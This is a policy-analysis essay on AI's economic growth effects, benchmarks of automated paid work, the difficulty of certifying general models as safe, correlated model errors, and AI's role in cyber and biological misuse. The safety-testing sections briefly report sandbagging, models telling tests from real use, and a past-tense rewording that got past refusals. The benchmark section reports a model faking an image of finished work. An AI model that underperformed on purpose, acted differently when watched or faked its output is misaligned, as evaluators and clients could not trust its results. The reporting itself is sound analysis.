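The table compares Acemoglu's multiplication with the task model when the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5 and displaced workers can move to other tasks.

| Share of tasks affected | Saving on each task | Gain by multiplication | Gain in the task model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.69% |
| 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 3.1% |
| 100% | 14.4% | 14% | 17% |
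| 50% | 90% | 45% | 131% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 576% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 8,300% |

For the small changes that Acemoglu expects, the shortcut is almost exact. It fails in the lower rows because it treats a cut in costs as an equal rise in output. That is nearly true of a 1% cut, but an economy that needs half as many resources for the same output can produce twice as much, and one that needs 19% can produce more than five times as much. The shortcut can never give more than a doubling, however capable AI becomes. It also leaves out buying AI workers and speeding up research, which cause most of the growth in the explosive models.

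In the third row, AI helps with every task in the economy, but productivity rises by only 17% over the decade, or about 1.6% a year. If AI is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces, breadth alone adds little to productivity.

### Experts who assume broad capability

The best evidence on what experts expect is a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, the institute questioned 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours to complete.

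Respondents first gave an overall forecast of US growth, then a forecast for each of three scenarios of AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance software engineers and paralegals, writes books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average.

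| Median forecast of annual growth | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The forecasts for the late 2040s are the relevant ones, because AI might not reach the full abilities described in the rapid-progress scenario until 2030, after the earlier forecast period has ended. Karger and colleagues summarise the experts' forecasts for that scenario as growth of around 4%. This is far below the 20% or more that GATE can produce and the 15% in the extreme Anthropic Institute scenario, though neither of those higher figures requires AI that can do most tasks.

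The task model gives a sense of how cautious the economists are. By the researchers' calculation, the economists' forecasts make the 2050 economy 25% larger with rapid AI progress than in their ordinary forecast. In the task model with σ at 0.5, AI would produce a gain of that size by making between 11% and 20% of the economy free, depending on whether displaced workers move. The respondents had just been asked to assume AI that surpasses people at most tasks. (Their ordinary forecast already includes some benefit from AI, so the true figure is somewhat higher.)

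In their written explanations, economists most often cited slow adoption, noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned shortages of power, chips and data centres, an ageing population and trade wars. Even with rapid progress, they expect generative AI to assist with only 24% of work hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050.

Cost may explain some of the delay. An ability counted as achieved once AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person, but a firm saves nothing by replacing a worker with an equally expensive machine. Computing costs have fallen quickly for decades, though, so cost is a weak reason to expect 3.5% growth in the late 2040s.

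Some respondents also seem not to have fully accepted the scenario. Those who departed from its wording most often assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. The economists' 25% also falls within the 18% to 48% range that Jones and Tonetti's formula gives for unlimited cognitive work without robots. Some of the apparent pessimism about adoption may therefore be doubt that AI will be broad enough to do physical work.

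### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

Cunningham has argued that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variation in economists' forecasts of 2030 growth. Each economist's own uncertainty accounted for about 84% of the variation, disagreement about how much the economy would grow within the same scenario for 16%, and disagreement about which scenario would happen for only 0.3%. The figures for 2050 are similar.

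The 0.3% is weaker evidence against Cunningham than it looks. The economists disagreed widely about the chance of rapid progress, with a quarter putting it at 6.7% or less and another quarter at 20% or more. But most of them expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth, so a 13-point gap in its probability changes their growth forecasts by only about 0.13 points. If they all believed that such AI would bring 30% growth, the same gap would change their forecasts by nearly four points. The result therefore describes people who already think that broad AI would have a modest effect, and they probably included few of the people who build explosive growth models.

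The researchers also caution that showing respondents charts of past growth may have pulled their answers towards historical rates. They add that the rapid scenario has no upper limit, so two people could both choose it while imagining very different AI systems.

### When would AI beat professionals at everything?

Most low forecasts cover about ten years, so a forecaster who expects broad AI later than that can predict little growth without doubting broad AI's eventual effects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a separate survey from April and May, in which the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance that it arrives by 2039. Superforecasters said 2047.

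The definition requires very broad capability. An AI system must outperform 90% of human professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in each, so falling short in a single occupation would delay the arrival of AGI. The cost limit is looser. The system may cost up to five times as much as a person, so AGI in this sense could at first be too expensive to replace almost anyone.

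These dates may also be too late. In the same survey, the experts' median prediction was that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% success. Anthropic's Mythos had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. That result measures depth in one field, so it is weak evidence about the slowest profession.

### Adoption, profits and jobs so far

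People have taken up generative AI faster than they took up personal computers or the internet. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that close to 53% of the population were using it within three years. Use at work started low, and Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that generative AI assisted 3.35% of US work hours in 2024.

If AI is narrow, and good at only a few kinds of work such as coding and customer support, its use should rise quickly in those jobs and then level off, whereas the use of broad AI, which is good at most things, should keep spreading into occupations that have little in common. The headline adoption rate doesn't show which is happening, because someone who uses a chatbot once a week to tidy up an email counts as a user in both cases.

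Profits are a worse guide. Narrow AI should raise profits in a few departments and broad AI should raise them across the whole firm, but if every competitor has the same AI, most of the savings go to customers through lower prices. Stanford HAI estimates that generative AI gives Americans $172 billion a year in value beyond what they pay for it, or about 0.6% of GDP. Neither company profits nor official growth figures include this value.

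The evidence on jobs is mixed as well. Karger and colleagues describe a US study in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers. A Danish study found a similar drop, but the drop was no larger at firms that had adopted AI. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, reports that clients now ask for AI in more kinds of work, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and more hours. This fits the view that AI helps workers better than the view that it replaces them, although bigger projects may be more likely to mention AI.

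### Tests on real paid work

The Remote Labor Index is a more direct test. It contains 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in 23 fields including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page says the projects represent over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000. An AI system gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with what the freelancer delivered. The score is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

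The best score on the test rose from 2.5% when it came out in October 2025 to 15.8% by July 2026. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reports that on 10 November Claude Fable 5.2 led with 41.3%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%.

This is very fast progress, and hard to reconcile with a forecast that assumes AI's abilities stay at their 2023 level. Better tools contributed to it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which presents the July results, explains that each model could use more than 30 professional programs and had a second AI system to criticise its drafts. The projects leave out client conversations, physical work and jobs that last for months, so 41% of these projects is much less than 41% of remote work.

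The pattern of failures is better evidence about breadth than the average is. An average of 41% could mean that AI succeeds at about two-fifths of the projects in every field, or that it is narrow and succeeds at nearly all of them in some fields and none in others. The actual pattern seems to be between these two. AI does best at audio, images, reports and finding data, and worst at projects whose many files must agree with one another, such as a 3D model of a house. In July, AI was as likely to succeed on projects that took people a long time as on short ones, and it failed at some quick jobs such as transcribing music.

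Even a good success rate may not save a client much money. In July the Center allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. At its 15.8% success rate, each acceptable result could cost as much as $950, while freelancers charged about $580 for the average project. With the same limit and a 41.3% success rate, the maximum would be about $360. The client also has to identify the acceptable results, and AI is bad at this. An automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a finished bathroom, and its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen.

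GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, consists of smaller and tidier tasks. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both tests to track AI's usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to prove that AI can do a whole profession. A fairly narrow system could write a specified report well but be unable to discover that the client needed a different one.

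Epoch AI found such a gap when it tested models on its own staff's work, which includes graphic design and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the marking criteria on average. A month later, Hong found that newer models still did not meet the standard for an employee. A well-drawn chart that plots the wrong data may meet most of the criteria and still be useless.

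### What would separate the two accounts

One explanation for slow growth is that AI's abilities are still too patchy to replace many workers. The other is that they are already broad, or soon will be, but firms are slow to use them. Both fit the modest effects so far, but they lead to different forecasts.

The share of whole jobs that AI completes without help would be the most informative figure, if testers reported it for each field and included work with clients. If the average on the Remote Labor Index reached 90%, with no field far behind, and the businesses that buy such work barely changed, slow adoption would be a better explanation than limited breadth. If the average stalled because a few fields stayed near zero, the problem would be limited breadth.

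Another sign is whether the weak fields catch up when a new general model comes out, or only after someone builds a specialized product for them. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked experienced workers to judge AI's performance on more than 6,000 work tasks. They found steady improvement across most tasks at once and little evidence of sudden jumps in small groups of tasks. This supports the broad account, but the sample included only text-based tasks that language models could plausibly do, which excluded the hardest cases for breadth.

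A stricter test is how quickly AI takes on tasks it wasn't built for. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic's report that Fable 5.2 can control robots on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. On a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it beat most of the AI systems built specifically for robot control. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the author asked the same model to turn a small USB keyboard into a games console. There seemed to be no public instructions, so the model worked out how the keyboard communicated by reading the code of two apps that control it, and then wrote six games. The author also notes that in most jobs, using a computer is only one of many tasks.

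The most useful measure for judging growth forecasts is the time between a demonstration like these and routine paid use. Economists expect generative AI to assist 10% of US work hours in 2030, or 24% if progress is rapid. If the share passes 24% well before 2030, their forecasts will have been too low because they compared AI with electricity. If it stays near 10% even as AI completes nearly all the projects in every field, they will have been right to expect slow adoption.

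## Why is a general system harder to certify as safe?

One reason hospitals and firms are slow to use AI is that somebody has to answer for its mistakes. For a narrow system, engineers and regulators have an established way to show that mistakes are rare enough:

1. State the intended use.
2. List the hazards and guard against each one.
3. Test the system on cases like those it will meet in use.
4. Work out how high the error rate could plausibly be.
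5. Approve that version for that use.

A general-purpose model is harder to certify because nobody can complete step 1, listing everything people will use it for, and every later step depends on that list.

### One disease, one camera

IDx-DR is a program that looks for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in photographs of the eye. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in 2018. The FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)* restricts it to adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of the disease, and to one model of camera. It also warns patients not to rely on the program for any other disease.

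Because the definition is so tight, the list of hazards is short. An operator might take a blurred photograph, for example, so the device has minimum standards for images. The consultancy Innolitics, which republishes FDA records, describes a test for a 2021 update in which untrained operators took good enough pictures. The possible outputs are also limited, since the program tells the doctor either to refer the patient to a specialist or to screen again in a year.

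BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* reports that in a trial of 900 patients, IDx-DR caught 87.4% of cases and correctly cleared 89.5% of the people without the disease. It missed about one case in eight. FDA authorisation means that the agency knew roughly how common a device's errors were and judged the device worth having despite them.

A new version needed its own clearance in 2022. The task had not changed, so the company could test the update on data from the original trial. According to the record at Innolitics, the new version caught 87.7% of cases, with a 95% interval from 82.2% to 92.0%. Reusing the data costs little, but if a developer keeps tuning a program to the same images, it may do worse on new ones.

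Few narrow devices go through a trial like this. Youn studied all 1,430 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 1995 to 2025. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 1,376 of them took a streamlined route, in which a company mainly has to show that its device is equivalent to one already on sale.

### A taxi with a fixed territory

A driverless taxi performs a much harder task than a retinal scanner, but its operator can still say where it will drive. Waymo's taxis drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

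Waymo's *Safety Impact* page covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in five areas of the United States. The taxis had about 3 crashes with serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets. Waymo also breaks the results down by hazard. The taxis had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear collisions.

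These are the company's own figures, but they are based on crash reports that federal rules require, and other evidence is consistent with them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of the rate, and its results are also consistent with the company's figures.

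The evidence is good for these cities and kinds of road but much weaker for a mountain pass in snow, where Waymo would need new evidence before it could claim the same safety.

### Three divided by the number of trials

If a system completes n independent trials without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. A system that fails with probability p on each trial has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of completing all n without a failure, and this chance is below 5% when p is higher than about 3/n. So 3,000 trials with no failures support, at 95% confidence, the claim that a system fails at most 0.1% of the time.

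Three of Waymo's areas have had no crashes with serious injury, which makes them a good test of the rule.

| Area | Miles driven | Upper bound, serious crashes per million miles | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles record is clearly better than human driving, and Austin's is borderline. Atlanta's record is just as clean, but the taxis haven't driven far enough there to show that they beat people at avoiding serious crashes. (Their record on less serious crashes in Atlanta is already much better than that of human drivers.)

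Now take a general model with 1,000 distinct uses. If each use needs its own bound, the number of trials goes up a thousandfold.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials for one use | Clean trials for 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 300,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 3 million |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 30 million |

Reaching 95% confidence that all 1,000 bounds hold at once would take even more trials, about 9,900 clean ones per use, or nearly 10 million in total.

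An AI company can easily run three million prompts, but it is hard to write three million realistic cases and find qualified people to judge the answers. At five minutes per answer, the judging alone would take one person about 125 years of full-time work.

If a model passes 3,000 test cases drawn at random from everything people do with it, its overall failure rate is probably below 0.1%. But if the 1,000 uses are equally common, each gets only about three trials, and the result is consistent with a model that fails at one of them every time. The general factor in benchmark scores gives only a first guess about how the model will perform in uses that nobody tested properly.

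The rule also assumes that the test cases resemble the real ones and that the system stays the same. The old bounds therefore don't cover new uses that people find for a model, and they no longer apply to any use once the developer updates the model.

The bound also doesn't hold against someone who is trying to make the system fail, because an attacker searches for an input that works rather than picking inputs at random. A model could refuse 99.99% of ordinary harmful requests and still comply every time with one particular wording.

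### Examining a model like a doctor

*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities for AI safety, defines verification as showing that a system meets its specification. A chatbot that drafts contracts, discusses rashes and writes software has no specification in this sense, only broad aims such as being helpful.

The FDA has encountered this problem in medical products that run on general models. An FDA official said at a November 2024 meeting that open-ended inputs and outputs make a product's intended use hard to define, according to RAPS, a publication for regulatory professionals.

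The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (August 2026), a discussion paper that does not set policy, suggests assessing such devices much as medicine assesses doctors. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) sums up the reasoning: nobody can test an open-ended device on every situation it might meet, and medicine doesn't test clinicians that way either. The FDA lists ten things to test, including whether the device recognises emergencies, stays within its role, indicates uncertainty and gives the same answer when someone rephrases the question. Trials in more realistic settings would follow.

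The comparison with doctors is helpful, but it makes AI look easier to certify than it is. Medical exams can be short partly because examiners know a lot about how human abilities go together. A doctor who can diagnose a rare fever can almost certainly count the tablets in a photograph, but *Humanity's First Exam* showed that even the best AI models sometimes fail easy questions.

The FDA seems aware that exams would leave gaps. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for close monitoring afterwards. This approach is reasonable when errors are frequent, small and easy to spot, but it works badly for an error that could do enormous harm the first time it happens.

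The FDA would evaluate the finished product, not the general model inside it. A company can therefore narrow its product until it has a specific intended use, and Innolitics notes that the FDA cleared a narrow, clinician-supervised language-model product in December 2025. But this approach doesn't settle who checks the general model.

### Tests for a few grave dangers

AI companies can't test their models on every use, so they pick a few very serious dangers and ask whether the model could cause them in *any* use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to write, describes how this works.

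Testers give the model tasks that a dangerous project would require, such as finding a way into a computer network or solving problems in a laboratory procedure. Companies set thresholds beforehand and attach a commitment to each. For example, if a model could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, the company must protect the model better against theft, restrict what it will answer and monitor its users. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated such plans.

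Most of these documents cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI that acts on its own. They contain little about wrong doses or bad legal advice. The assessment of IDx-DR covered the known hazards of a single use, but an AI company tests its model for a few hazards across all uses and leaves the rest to whoever builds a product on it.

The thresholds are also vaguer than those for aircraft or nuclear power stations, where regulators can set a numerical limit on risk. Bengio and colleagues say computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

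Researchers find that tests before release often predict real behaviour poorly. Many benchmarks do not measure the skill they are meant to, because models can find shortcuts to the answers, for example in a multiple-choice exam. Good scores can also hide problems that appear in use. In one experiment, language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed. Testers also cannot anticipate everything users will do. For example, some models that refused a harmful request answered it when a user put it in the past tense.

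### Why a failed attempt proves little

A model that breaks into a test network once has the ability to do so, but a failed attempt has several possible explanations besides a lack of ability.

Testers can miss a dangerous capability by chance. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 0.3% of attempts, a tester who tries 100 times has a 74% chance of seeing no successes. A criminal who can try 1,000 times, and can tell when an attempt has worked, has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

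A model may also score poorly because the tester prompted it badly. Even a hint in the prompt can raise the score, as it did on the counting test described earlier. Safety testers therefore try to draw out a model's full ability, which they call elicitation. They rewrite the prompts, supply software tools, allow more time and attempts, and sometimes train the model further on the task. Nobody knows when elicitation is complete, because a better prompt or tool may always exist. Bengio and colleagues point out that the results of attack exercises vary with who takes part, how many rounds they get and which tools the model can use.

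The model may also perform below its ability in a test, which researchers have seen in experiments and call sandbagging. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use. This undermines the statistics as well as the individual result, because the 3/n rule works only if the system behaves the same way during and after the test. IDx-DR, by contrast, cannot distinguish a photograph taken in a trial from one taken in a clinic.

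Finally, a test result showing that a model can't do a task can go out of date, because a model that failed in March could succeed in June with better tools. Much recent progress has come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, including more computing time for each answer.

This is why some companies no longer wait for proof of danger before adding safeguards. In 2025, several added them to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This is the right approach when the possible harm is so large, but it means restricting some harmless models.

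### Arguments that a model is safe enough

Someone has to decide whether a system's test results justify releasing it. One way to do this is with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Waymo uses one to judge whether its cars are ready, since crash statistics are only available once the cars are on the road.

A safety case for a general model might start from the claim that releasing it will not help anyone make a biological weapon. The developer could use capability tests to argue that the model lacks the knowledge to help. Once a model is too capable for that argument, the developer has to argue that its safeguards will hold: the model refuses such requests, a filter blocks dangerous answers, and staff close the accounts of people who keep asking. The evidence is then a record of how well those safeguards withstood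 skilled attackers.

Setting out the argument lets critics see what each claim rests on and challenge the weakest part. When the argument relies on layers of safeguards, the weakest part is often the assumption that they fail independently. If three safeguards each miss one attack in ten, one attack in a thousand gets past all three when their misses are unrelated, but one in ten does when they all miss the same attacks.

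A safety case also needs a reviewer with the authority to reject it. Some laws now require companies to test their most capable models, but Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that there was no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

### When one fault is everywhere

Faults in a general model are harder to find, and they can also do more damage because many organisations use the same model.

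Suppose that 1,000 organisations each run a separate AI tool with a 1% chance of a serious failure this year. About 10 tools will fail, and almost certainly fewer than 30. If the organisations all rely on one model with the same 1% chance, the average number of failures is still 10, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 1,000. When ten hospitals lose a system, other hospitals can take their patients, but if every hospital loses it on the same day, along with the pharmacies and insurers, nobody has spare capacity.

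Bengio and colleagues call this a single point of failure, and note that a few models already support products in healthcare, finance and education. Using models from different companies reduces the risk only if those models make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

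| Set of questions | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but models from different companies also shared many errors. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched. If that continues, better models will have fewer faults but share a larger proportion of them.

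Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would also tend to choose the same ones. If the answer key contains mistakes, good models will also agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong. The study has no human comparison, so it can't show how much of the overlap is specific to AI.

Whatever the reason models make the same mistakes, combining their answers corrects fewer errors than it would if their mistakes were unrelated. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. If fifteen models were each right 80% of the time and made unrelated errors, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

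Shared errors also weaken safety testing, because developers increasingly use one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, since a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. The FDA's discussion paper would allow a language model to judge a medical device if the judge is independent of the device's maker and the developer of the device's model. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that using a judge from a different company is not enough to prevent shared errors.

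Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, with language models scoring real CVs. Twenty firms used the same job description, and each interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have had no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% had none. If all the firms used the same model, they would reject the same 75%. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, but a good one whom the model misjudged would be rejected by all twenty firms.

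In a second simulation, however, each firm had one job to fill and kept making offers until someone accepted. When all the firms shared a single model, successful applicants got jobs they liked better, because the people the model favoured had several offers to choose from. The firms did worst with a shared model and best with the latest model from each AI company, even though those models had more errors in common than a random selection, so accuracy can matter more than variety.

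### Inspecting and repairing once for everyone

A shared model also has an advantage, because one good inspection can protect everyone who uses it. A thousand separate tools would need a thousand inspections, many of them brief. The FDA took three decades to authorise its 1,430 AI devices, mostly through its quicker review route. A single model used by thousands of firms can justify months of work by the best testers, and when they find a fault, the developer can fix it for all those firms at once.

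The FDA's paper describes a version of this idea in which a developer could file confidential information about its model once, and any number of device makers could then refer to it. But Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective. Filing would also be voluntary, and developers have little reason to disclose their models' weaknesses.

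This limit would apply to any central inspection. It can find faults in the model itself, such as a wording that defeats its safeguards or incorrect information about a common drug, but not faults that depend on how one hospital's software feeds patient records to the model. So the advantage of central inspection is greatest for misuse and security, where the same weakness threatens everyone, and smallest for ordinary errors in specialised work.

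Repairing a model centrally also changes every product that runs on it, including those already tested and approved in their earlier form. A change that fixes one fault might introduce another and deliver it to everyone at the same time. The FDA asks how device makers should detect and respond to such updates, and suggests contracts and technical controls. Developers could reduce the danger by sending each update to a small share of users first, though everyone else would keep the old fault for longer.

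## Which dangers need breadth, and which need only one strong skill?

If an AI system has to be good at nearly everything to help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack, those dangers will arrive at about the same time as the large economic gains. If one strong skill is enough, they could arrive decades earlier.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones argues that the weak links that delay the benefits of AI may speed up the risks, because damage to a single link can do great harm. An AI that was superhuman at software engineering and ordinary at everything else would add little to GDP, but a criminal could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

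### What one broken link costs

The task model gives a rough idea of how lopsided this is. We change only one task in the economy of ten equally important tasks, which has an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 and an initial output of 1.

| What happens to one task | Total output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited supply | 1.11 | +11% |
| Doubles | 1.05 | +5% |
| Halves | 0.91 | −9% |
| Falls by 90% | 0.53 | −47% |
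| Stops | 0 | −100% |

The table becomes more lopsided as σ falls. Economists who expect slow growth because tasks are hard to substitute should therefore also expect disruption to be expensive.

Real disruptions have been much milder than those in the bottom rows. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, cites a single faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike that grounded flights, made hospitals cancel surgery and stopped banks from processing transactions. No AI or attacker was involved. The update caused over $5 billion of damage, about 0.02% of a year's American output.

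In November 2026 a cyberattack took down online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the prime minister said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, though the government has not identified them. Regular payments continued. The department told people with urgent needs to phone and said it could backdate some new claims.

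So one broken link is enough only if nothing can replace it and nobody can wait. The bottom rows of the table are based on a whole task stopping everywhere, but an attacker usually stops it at one organisation for a few days. Jones's argument is most convincing for harm that spreads by itself or that nobody can reverse, such as a pandemic.

The argument also weakens some reassurance drawn from Jones's work. Princeton (2026), summarising a talk by Jones and Tonetti, suggests that a 75-year delay before explosive growth may give humanity time to deal with inequality and with AI's existential risks. The delay helps with problems that come with great wealth, but it gives no extra time to deal with misuse if the dangerous skills arrive before the explosive growth.

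### An attack is also a chain

One reply to Jones is that harmful projects also have weak links. Suppose a project has five independent steps, and a group has a 30% chance of completing each. Its chance of completing all five is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. A specialised tool that guarantees one step raises this only to 0.81%. A general assistant that raises the chance of completing each step to 60% raises it to 7.8%.

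On these numbers the general assistant is far more dangerous, but the result depends on who the users are. Unlike the novices, experts might have a 90% chance of success at each of four steps and only a 1% chance at the fifth. The specialised tool makes the fifth step certain. The general assistant doubles the chance of success at every step, up to a maximum of 95%.

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
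| No AI | 0.24% | 0.66% |
| Specialised tool | 0.81% | 66% |
| General assistant | 7.8% | 1.6% |
| Both | 13% | 81% |

The specialised tool makes the experts 100 times more likely to succeed because it solves the only step holding them back. It does little for novices, who still fail at other steps.

The chain also weakens Jones's argument less than it seems to. An economy needs thousands of tasks done cheaply every day, while an attacker needs only a few, has to succeed only once, and may not care about the cost. Most serious attacks therefore take more than one skill but far less breadth than explosive growth requires, so Jones's point about timing still holds.

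### Biology: more people, or a higher limit

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) draws almost the same distinction between two kinds of AI. Language models may increase the number of people able to misuse biology, because they explain existing knowledge to non-experts and help them troubleshoot. Biological design tools, which are trained on biological data to design proteins and other molecules, may raise the limit of what experts can do, and with it the worst possible harm. Together, the two could let many more people reach that higher limit.

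Past programmes failed at individual steps. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had a trained virologist but still could not make a biological weapon, partly because he misunderstood some basic points and could not get one procedure to work. Sandbrink also notes that the Soviet and Iraqi programmes struggled to coordinate large teams in secret. If a general system did the work of several specialists, fewer people would have to keep the secret. The five-step arithmetic does not include this effect of breadth.

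Sandbrink called most of these risks speculative in 2023. The best evidence since then on novices comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 77 people had the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, and another 76 had the internet alone. Both groups worked without guidance for eight weeks on five laboratory tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus.

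Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. However, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Because so few people finished all three tasks, the result is compatible with anything from a large fall in the completion rate with AI to a 2.6-fold rise.

When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the interval again included no benefit. If success at each of the three core tasks were independent, gains of that size would make completing all three about 2.7 times as likely, but the estimate was only 1.3. The same few able people may have done well at every task and would have finished without help. If so, the five-step example exaggerates how fast small gains compound.

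AI seems to help novices much more with digital tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of these tasks, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026).

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has been more worried than the laboratory trial would suggest. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports AISI's December 2025 findings that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a sensitive virology task, and that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory work in its internal studies. Part of the difference is that writing a plan is only one step in carrying out an attack. The trial also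 used models that are now more than a year old, so it did not measure how much today's models would help.

Specialised AI models are also extending what experts can do. Researchers have used two such models, Evo and Evo 2, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. Chan and colleagues know of no published study that has taken a new human pathogen from AI design to laboratory test.

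Language models and biological models need different safeguards. Developers can train a language model to refuse a request, but a model that works on genetic sequences cannot infer the user's intent. Protection then depends on restricting access to the model and on DNA synthesis companies screening their orders. In one survey of biological AI tools, 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were already fully open source. Laws written for general-purpose models may not cover such tools.

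### When a general model runs the specialised one

Specialised biological tools usually take expertise to run, which has kept novices from using them. In the RAND report *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven leading language models could remove that barrier.

Many of the models scored about 80% when asked which tool performs a given function. They did worse when they had to work out which tool a realistic project needed. They could also operate two such tools, though most sometimes made mistakes, often in handling data. More biological detail in the prompt did not reliably help, so even an expert might struggle to get consistent results from them. The leading commercial models often refused the riskier requests.

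In the five-step table, this moves novices from the third row towards the last. General models may also make some specialised tools unnecessary. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which Claude designed new proteins to bind to chosen targets, and laboratory tests confirmed that they worked.

### Why biological attacks are still rare

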